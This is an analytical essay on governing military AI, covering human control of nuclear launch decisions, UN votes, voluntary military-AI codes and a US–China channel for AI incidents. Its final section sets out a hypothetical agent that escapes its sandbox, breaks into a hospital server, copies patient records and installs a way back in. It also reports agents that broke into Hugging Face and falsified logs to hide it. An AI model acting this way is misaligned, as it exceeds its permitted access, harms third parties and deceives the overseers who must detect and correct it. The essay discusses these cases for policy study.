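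If A had promised only what Biden and Xi promised, it kept its pledge, because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. A would also have followed the principle that India supports.

Whether A broke the 2022 pledge depends on what happened between the satellite and the president. Identifying an attack is surely an action critical to informing the president's decision. A broke the pledge if the software sent its alert straight to the president, but kept it if officers examined the raw infrared images, compared them with radar and wrongly concluded that the missiles were real. The case is harder if an officer had 20 seconds and pressed "confirm". That officer was certainly involved but hardly in control, because there was no time to find a reason to disagree.

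A could also have set up its system to launch unless the president cancelled within five minutes. The president's silence would then be enough to start a nuclear war, even if the phone line had simply failed. A might still argue that the president had control throughout, and neither pledge explicitly rules out this arrangement. By contrast, if software that checks launch orders accepted a forged one, A would clearly have failed to keep human control, because nobody with the authority to order a launch had done so.

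A president who launched nuclear weapons because of a misread radar screen, without any use of AI, would have kept all of the pledges, because none of them requires the decision to be correct. A rule about evidence would do more to prevent such a launch. The United States, for example, looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, before it treats a warning as reliable. AI could weaken that safeguard if one model combined both sets of data and showed officers a single score, because the model's mistake would look like agreement between independent sources.

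### American law

Under American law, no other official can veto a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out, although they must refuse an unlawful one. The human control that the United States has promised therefore rests largely with one person, who may have only minutes to decide.

The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision covers parts of communications and launch but doesn't mention early warning. It is also only a statement of policy, with no penalty for officials who ignore it.

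The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have gone further. It barred the government from spending money on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A government can enforce a spending ban on itself to some extent, because auditors can look for the contract and officials who break the ban risk their careers. But this ban would not have stopped a launch that the president ordered because of a false alarm, and another country could not have enforced it.

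### Why nuclear powers voted against human control

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

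*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the non-binding UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the text. It is broader than the Lima statement, which covers one decision. It does not ban AI, since it assumes that some of these systems will contain it. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons, and to tell other states voluntarily how they put those policies into practice.

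The reason the United States, the United Kingdom and France gave in their joint statement was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then restated their own pledge. Their complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament and reducing risk. It therefore offers little support to a government that wants to use AI to improve its warning systems. Japan abstained for a similar reason, while Australia also wanted more balance but voted in favour.

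The three governments say they have long followed this principle, so the missing paragraph about benefits hardly explains their votes against it. They probably objected more to being asked to explain how they apply it. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to avoid the new expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. American policy had also hardened more generally. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI in the same session, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US government warned that the broader text could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

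In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate was more direct, calling the resolution premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control. He or she added that such sensitive matters were primarily for nuclear-armed states to discuss, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions is fair, as the false alarm shows, but Russia would not need a definition of AI to promise that a person will decide whether to launch.

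According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the text covered only command systems and overlooked other links between AI and nuclear weapons. AI outside the command system can also make nuclear war more likely. For example, if a rival's AI became good at finding mobile launchers or submarines, a government might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and decide to launch earlier in a crisis. No pledge so far would reduce that danger.

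Some supporters also had doubts. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland's delegate said that the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about the next steps. Switzerland also thought that one paragraph confused ordinary computer risks, such as intrusion, with risks specific to AI. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition during consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support the text.

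The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026. India made its October statement during that session's debate on nuclear weapons. An agenda item lets states discuss the subject, but it does not require them to vote again or require the nuclear powers to publish anything.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and obliges its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Its review conferences are a natural place to make a common pledge on AI, because all five attend along with most of the world. However, the conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, and Jiji Press reports that the 2026 conference ended in May without reaching it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed to reach consensus. Any language on AI in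 the 2026 drafts is therefore not an agreed commitment, and the 2022 pledge remains a statement by three governments.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans the weapons for its parties. On 4 December 2026, at their first review conference, held in New York, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. Another 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

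The declaration by the ban treaty's parties lists early warning among the systems in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, so it covers the stage where the false alarm began. But the parties have no nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed states that could act on their appeal have accepted no obligation to them. The United States, the United Kingdom and France also reject any suggestion that the treaty contributes to customary law.

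### A five-power statement or a treaty

A joint statement by the five NPT nuclear-weapon states would be the easiest next step. Four of them have already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a statement limited to that decision would need a new commitment only from Russia. It would also meet Russia's demand that nuclear powers discuss the subject among themselves. The five already sponsor a dialogue, begun in 2009, between experts and young scholars on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the dialogue does not cover the links between AI and nuclear weapons, but the governments could add them. The joint statement would not include India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

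The wording would matter more than the number of signatures. If the five powers repeated the Lima sentence, they would endorse a rule that would still allow the false alarm scenario. Adopting the 2022 language on "informing" decisions would be a much bigger concession for China and Russia, because they would be accepting limits on how they use AI in early warning. This broader wording is worth pursuing, even if negotiators have to start with the narrower Lima wording.

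The *Group Statement* organised by APLN, a network of policy experts in the Asia-Pacific region, urged the five powers to issue a statement before the 2026 NPT conference endorsing "fail-safe" reviews, in which each government examines its own nuclear systems for ways that an error, a cyberattack or an unauthorised act could lead to a launch. A review requires no treaty or verification, and a government benefits from finding a fault in its own warning software even if its rival never looks for one. In the false alarm, a good review might have led A to keep one source of warning data free of AI, so that officers could compare it with the score. But outsiders cannot tell whether a review was thorough or whether the government fixed what it found.

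A treaty could set more exact rules, such as forbidding systems that launch weapons unless somebody cancels and requiring people to compare two independent sources before a warning reaches a leader. It would legally bind the states that ratified it, but there is little sign that nuclear-armed states would negotiate one. Six of the nine voted against a resolution that only asked for human control. The United States also stayed away from the UN's first informal exchange on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare 2026). A court would not be much use either, because the United Kingdom, for example, excludes most nuclear disputes from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

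Verification would be harder still. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not who or what would give the order to fire. As with targeting software, a rival that inspected A's warning software would learn how to fool it, and A could change the software after the inspectors left. Other states could confirm that a government had published a doctrine. They might also watch a demonstration in which two officers had to act together to launch a missile, but this would not prove that the real system worked the same way. Even if better inspection methods revealed less about the software, a government would still have to let foreigners near its most secret computers.

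The promise to keep a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons probably needs the least checking. Most governments have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. A government that automated retaliation to deter an attack would also want its enemies to know, because the threat could not deter them otherwise. These reasons are weaker for a state such as North Korea, which fears that an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders. They are also weaker for early warning in every state, because a government can gain a few minutes by automating its analysis and has no reason to disclose this.

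## Voluntary codes for military AI

Armies use AI to fire weapons and watch for nuclear attack, but also for many other tasks, such as scheduling aircraft repairs, translating intercepted messages, planning supply routes and suggesting courses of action to commanders. The only international texts that deal specifically with this wider range of uses are political commitments. The main ones are the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the documents from three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). UN member states have also voted on a resolution about military AI every year since 2024. The United States led or supported most of this work at first, but since 2025 it has opposed or avoided much of it.

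### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The United States announced its declaration on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, and the number later passed 50, without China or Russia. The February version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version leaves this out.

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures for all "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title, explain that this term covers AI used for payroll, promotions, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders, as well as in weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant, although its stated goal is to promote the text.

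An army might buy software that recommends routes for supply convoys, using drone footage, weather data and reports of past ambushes. The software is not a weapon, so the army would not normally have to review it as one. Under measure A, the army should adopt the declaration's principles and put them into practice. Under measure B, it should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep its use of AI lawful. In a legal review, a lawyer might check whether the software tends to send military trucks through crowded villages. But Steene and Jenks also count training in the law of war and channels for reporting violations as appropriate steps, so the army could satisfy measure B without any lawyer looking at the software.

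Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The declaration doesn't define this term, so an army could treat a route planner as ordinary logistics even though a bad route could lead a convoy into a minefield. Measure C also doesn't cover the use of a system after deployment. For that, Steene and Jenks point to the measures on law, care and training.

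Measure D concerns unintended bias. If most ambush reports come from one district because most patrols went there, software that relies on those reports may wrongly rate roads elsewhere as safe. The measure does not rule out deliberate preferences, such as favouring air-defence specialists in promotion software because the army is short of them. Measure E asks the relevant personnel to exercise "appropriate care", which adds little to what any army already expects.

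Measure F is more demanding, because the army's own staff should be able to audit the data, methods and design procedures behind the software, so a supplier could not keep them secret from its customer. However, Steene and Jenks specify that the measure gives no such access to anyone outside the state's defence establishment, so an ally whose trucks join the convoy would have no right to see the test results.

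Measure G covers training for people who use the software and for those who approve its use. They should understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a road has flooded should not send trucks down it just because the software shows it as open. Under measure H, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses. If the army later used its route planner to evacuate civilians by bus, it would need to define that as a new use and, under measure I, test the system for it. Under measure I, systems should be tested throughout their lives, and those that keep learning should also be monitored, to check that critical safety features still work.

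Finally, measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to notice unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. A route planner, for example, is easy to switch off, but the convoy still needs a route, so the safeguard is of little use unless the army keeps people who can plan one from a map.

Endorsing states say they "will" carry out these measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. Each government decides what is appropriate, and the declaration sets no deadline, reporting form or outside reviewer. If one state's army never tested its software, other endorsers would probably not find out.

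### The directive behind it

Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews required by US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 as an example of measure C. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in 2012 as the first American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, weeks before the United States unveiled the declaration. The directive is much more exact than the declaration but also much narrower, because it applies to weapons and not to uses such as payroll or route planning.

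According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

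The directive binds American officials, so it is stronger inside the Pentagon than any promise to foreign governments. But the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking other governments, and outsiders know little about how it works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process.

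On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

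A revision need not weaken the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software between finding a target and striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, some targeting software might need senior approval for the first time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours an update over a complete rewrite.

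The Pentagon has also challenged limits set by its suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy requiring vendors to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Political Declaration gives suppliers no role, so it doesn't address such disputes.

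The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the declaration. It could adopt a weaker directive without having to withdraw, because measure C does not specify who must approve a system or what they must check.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring companies, researchers and campaigners together with governments. The 2023 summit's Call to Action invited states to develop national strategies and principles for military AI and to share what they learned. The summit also set up an independent commission to write more detailed guidance. The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, was more substantive. It stated that people remain responsible for what military AI does and covered legal reviews, testing and appropriate human involvement in the use of force.

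The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after being postponed from September 2025. In its Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) said it was time to put the earlier principles into practice. Many of its suggestions are specific enough for an army to adopt. It recommends that soldiers help to develop and test the systems they will use, and have a period of structured familiarisation before using them in operations. It also recommends that governments build testing requirements into procurement, keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint somebody, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work. If a convoy drove into an ambush, an audit trail could show investigators whether the software had recommended that road or the dispatcher had overruled the software.

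The text also states that decision-support systems advising commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the task and the operator's training and fatigue. It proposes voluntary confidence-building measures between states, including joint exercises, exchanges of methods for legal review, visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could arrive before the methods for checking such systems.

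The wording is softer than the Political Declaration's. States should "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" clear chains of command, and share information on their policies "where consistent with national security". Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 signatories, including the United Kingdom, France, Ukraine, Pakistan and Türkiye, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

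| | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023** | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Political Declaration, November 2023** | 32 states, later more than 50 | Wrote and endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| **Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024** | About 60 states | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| **Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 states, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

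China endorsed the text of the first summit, in The Hague, but not that of the second, in Seoul. Dawn's report describes the supporters of both summits as about 60 states, including the United States but not China, which matches only Seoul.

Several delegates and others at A Coruña told Reuters that one reason for the low number was that strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where they were heading, made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). A code that requires so little should be easy to endorse, but governments also have little reason to annoy Washington by endorsing it.

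### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee approved their first resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

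Only 31 member states sent their views. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) compare this with the 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier, and suggest that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. In his June 2025 report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states. He also noted a concern that codes negotiated outside the UN, such as the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts, could fragment the rules and undermine more inclusive efforts.

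In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first, joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against. In its explanation of vote, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States extended its warning about centralised global control to American "warfighters". China neither opposed nor abstained in either vote.

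The American fear was large for a resolution whose main decision was to hold three days of informal talks, but it concerned where those talks might lead. The sponsors had not ruled anything out, and the Dutch delegate argued for a step-by-step approach without a fixed endpoint.

The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants discussed the Maven Smart System, software that American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these options, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most participants wanted to keep talking.

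On 30 October 2026 the committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. This goes further than informal exchanges but commits governments only to discussion.

The major powers still fund some work on the subject. In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute is writing voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, and in October it announced a forum for governments, industry and researchers.

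### Have the codes changed what armies do?

There is little public evidence that endorsing a code has led a state to change its doctrine, procurement or review procedures. This is partly because the Political Declaration largely described what its first supporters were already doing. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles and note that NATO had adopted very similar wording. When the United States or a NATO ally follows that measure, it may just be following its own earlier policy.

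In November 2024, for example, Britain's defence ministry issued detailed internal rules on dependable AI, which include making senior officers responsible for it. The rules cover much of the same ground as the declaration, which Britain had endorsed. The declaration may have encouraged the officials who wrote them, but the rules did not originate with it, because they put into effect a British policy from June 2022, eight months before the declaration appeared.

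The most useful test would be to find an endorser that had no such policy in 2023, has since introduced one and has publicly explained what it took from the code. The endorsing states promised to publish information that could reveal such a case. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which describes a side event at the UN, advertises expert exchanges, shared best practices and help with capacity building. These activities could well lead to new procedures, but they are not themselves evidence that any army has changed its practices.

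American procedures have changed in more than one direction. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules that took effect in September 2026 require human approval when AI-written code alters a safety-critical function, and require developers to record which models and significant datasets they used. These rules fit the declaration's measures on auditing and testing, but they seem to have grown out of the Pentagon's own software policy.

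On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the equipment. Ten days may be enough to review a simple radio jammer but too short for software that decides which flying objects are hostile, especially if reviewers need to ask for more tests. The United States could say it was complying either way, because the declaration asks only for "appropriate" legal steps and testing. It is hard to show that a code has changed an army's behaviour when the army could tighten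 or relax its reviews and still comply.

### Practice first, or a substitute for law

Supporters of voluntary codes hope that armies will try out the rules, find that they work and later accept them as law. This has happened with other dangerous technologies. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what states should report after a nuclear accident. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded the following April, the Soviet Union was still slow to warn its neighbours. The accident made governments willing to accept binding rules, and they used the guidelines to draft a convention on early notification, which they adopted that September.

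The REAIM texts could serve the same purpose. If software sent an army's missiles into a crowded market, negotiators would already have language on audit trails, incident reports and training, and would not have to spend time drafting it from scratch. Officers who had tried these measures could tell them which ones were practical.

The codes are less likely to become customary law by themselves. Steene and Jenks stress that the Political Declaration adds no legal obligations, so an army that follows it can always say it did so by choice, not because the law required it. Many years of voluntary practice would not be enough to make the codes binding. A code in place since 2002, for example, provides for states to announce their ballistic missile launches in advance. It is still voluntary, and China has never joined.

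Critics worry that governments offer voluntary codes to avoid treaties. There is good evidence for this in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the United States has repeatedly proposed non-binding rules as the alternative to a protocol. The concern is less convincing for the rest of military AI, because states are not negotiating a treaty that the codes could displace. Russia, which opposes binding rules, also voted against the first two UN resolutions. If it saw non-binding rules as a way to avoid binding ones, it would have had good reason to support them.

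Some of the uses these codes also cover need law much more than others. An army has reason to test a route planner because errors can kill its own drivers, so a voluntary code that spreads good testing methods may be enough. When software recommends targets, the people killed by mistakes are often civilians in another country, and the army may never learn of the mistake. It therefore has less reason to test carefully, and a code that lets each government judge what is appropriate does little to change that.

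## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China, neither of which endorsed the latest code for military AI, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Such an incident might involve an experimental AI agent escaping from a laboratory in one country and breaking into computers in the other. The agreement is a political commitment. The two governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident, who would answer a warning or what should happen after a warning.

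### From Geneva to Washington

The idea goes back to November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at a meeting in Woodside, California. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. Four people who attended later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese delegation treated that danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The only participant the newspaper names is an American, and a Chinese account might well explain the failure differently.

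In Lima that November, Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks on AI but found little interest.

That changed in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's May visit to Beijing, shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that almost no American policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

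Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talks on AI between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The meeting took place during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two teams, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

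Bessent and He also negotiate over trade, which gives the AI talks access to both leaders but exposes the talks to any dispute over tariffs and chips. The next dispute may come soon, because the trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results instead of a joint text. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

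The lists match in substance. Both include a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, another exchange by the end of November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if anyone has to decide which systems the channel covers, since a fairly ordinary AI agent can break into a badly protected server but might not count as "super intelligence".

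China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". A working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' agreement and avoid miscalculation. The article does not mention a finished memorandum. It is also unclear how the military line and the AI channel would work together if a military's own AI caused the incident.

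The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said at the White House that AI must stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A channel for warnings is compatible with both positions, which is probably why the two leaders could agree on one.

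### The Shenzhen understanding

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out larger ambitions on 10 November, when he said he expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on the US television channel CNBC the next day. He gave two versions of their understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

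If the understanding covers every military decision, an officer has to take part each time software picks a target. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a general could order an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets. A small operation, such as sinking one patrol boat, might not require human involvement.

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication on the safety risks of AI and for AI that "always remains under human control", almost the same words he had used in September. The account does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi saw some guardrails as positive, at least at a minimal level. When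 asked what that level was, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

States can bind themselves orally, but only if they intend to, and only one of the two governments has publicly described the promise made in Shenzhen. That understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which appeared in both governments' summaries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions. Liao fears that wartime pressure will lead to automation bias unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

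The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December.

### A break-in at a hospital

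Suppose a company in California is training an agent to find security flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital's server in Chengdu, where it copies the patient records and installs a program that will let it return.

Similar incidents have already happened. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

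If the agent has falsified its logs, the company's engineers may not discover the break-in until Thursday. The hospital might find the intruder on Tuesday. Its security staff would see an attack from rented computers in Virginia, which might look like an operation by an American spy agency. A warning from the United States would be most valuable on Tuesday and Wednesday, when nobody there would yet know about the break-in.

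The problem is worse for models with public weights, because their developers can see much less of how people use them. If the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model and attacked a hospital in Ohio, the developer might have no logs.

The US government might not find out about a safety incident at an American AI company. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires these companies to report such incidents to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Under the White House accord of September 2026, signatory companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but they do not have to tell a regulator or meet a deadline. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents, but it cannot compel anyone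 to use them.

State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Chengdu break-in injured nobody, so the company's lawyers could reasonably decide that the law did not apply, unless they thought the falsified logs were serious enough to qualify.

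New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws cover the main American developers, but the developers report to state officials. California's emergency office may, but need not, pass a report on to the federal government, and no state can require the federal government to inform China.

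The Chinese government has more power over its companies but would not necessarily learn more. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. An official in Beijing who heard that a Chinese AI agent had attacked the Ohio hospital might therefore struggle to find out whether it was true.

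**Someone decides that it is serious enough.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington should report the Chengdu break-in as soon as it finds out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's rule, Washington would not have to report the break-in while the agent was only copying files, until the hospital's systems failed.

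A low threshold would produce many messages about trivial break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold could delay the warning until after the victim has blamed the other government. A better test might be whether the victim could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack by a state. This test would cover the Chengdu server from the first day, but not an agent that guessed the password to a shop's website.

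Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible, but a government that receives a warning often cannot tell which it is facing. Sisson proposes that both countries' leaders be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Washington has to decide how much to tell China. A full explanation would include the flaw the agent exploited, which China could use against other computers, and would show what an unreleased American model can do. A useful first message could be much shorter. It might give the time of the break-in, the addresses of the computers the agent used, instructions for removing the program it left behind and a statement that nobody ordered the attack. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive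 information.

The governments have not announced who would staff the channel. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither runs an agency that investigates hacking. If a message about a hacked hospital reached the trade officials under He at night, they would have to find the right person at the internet regulator, the police or the security ministry before the hospital's own complaint led someone to order retaliation.

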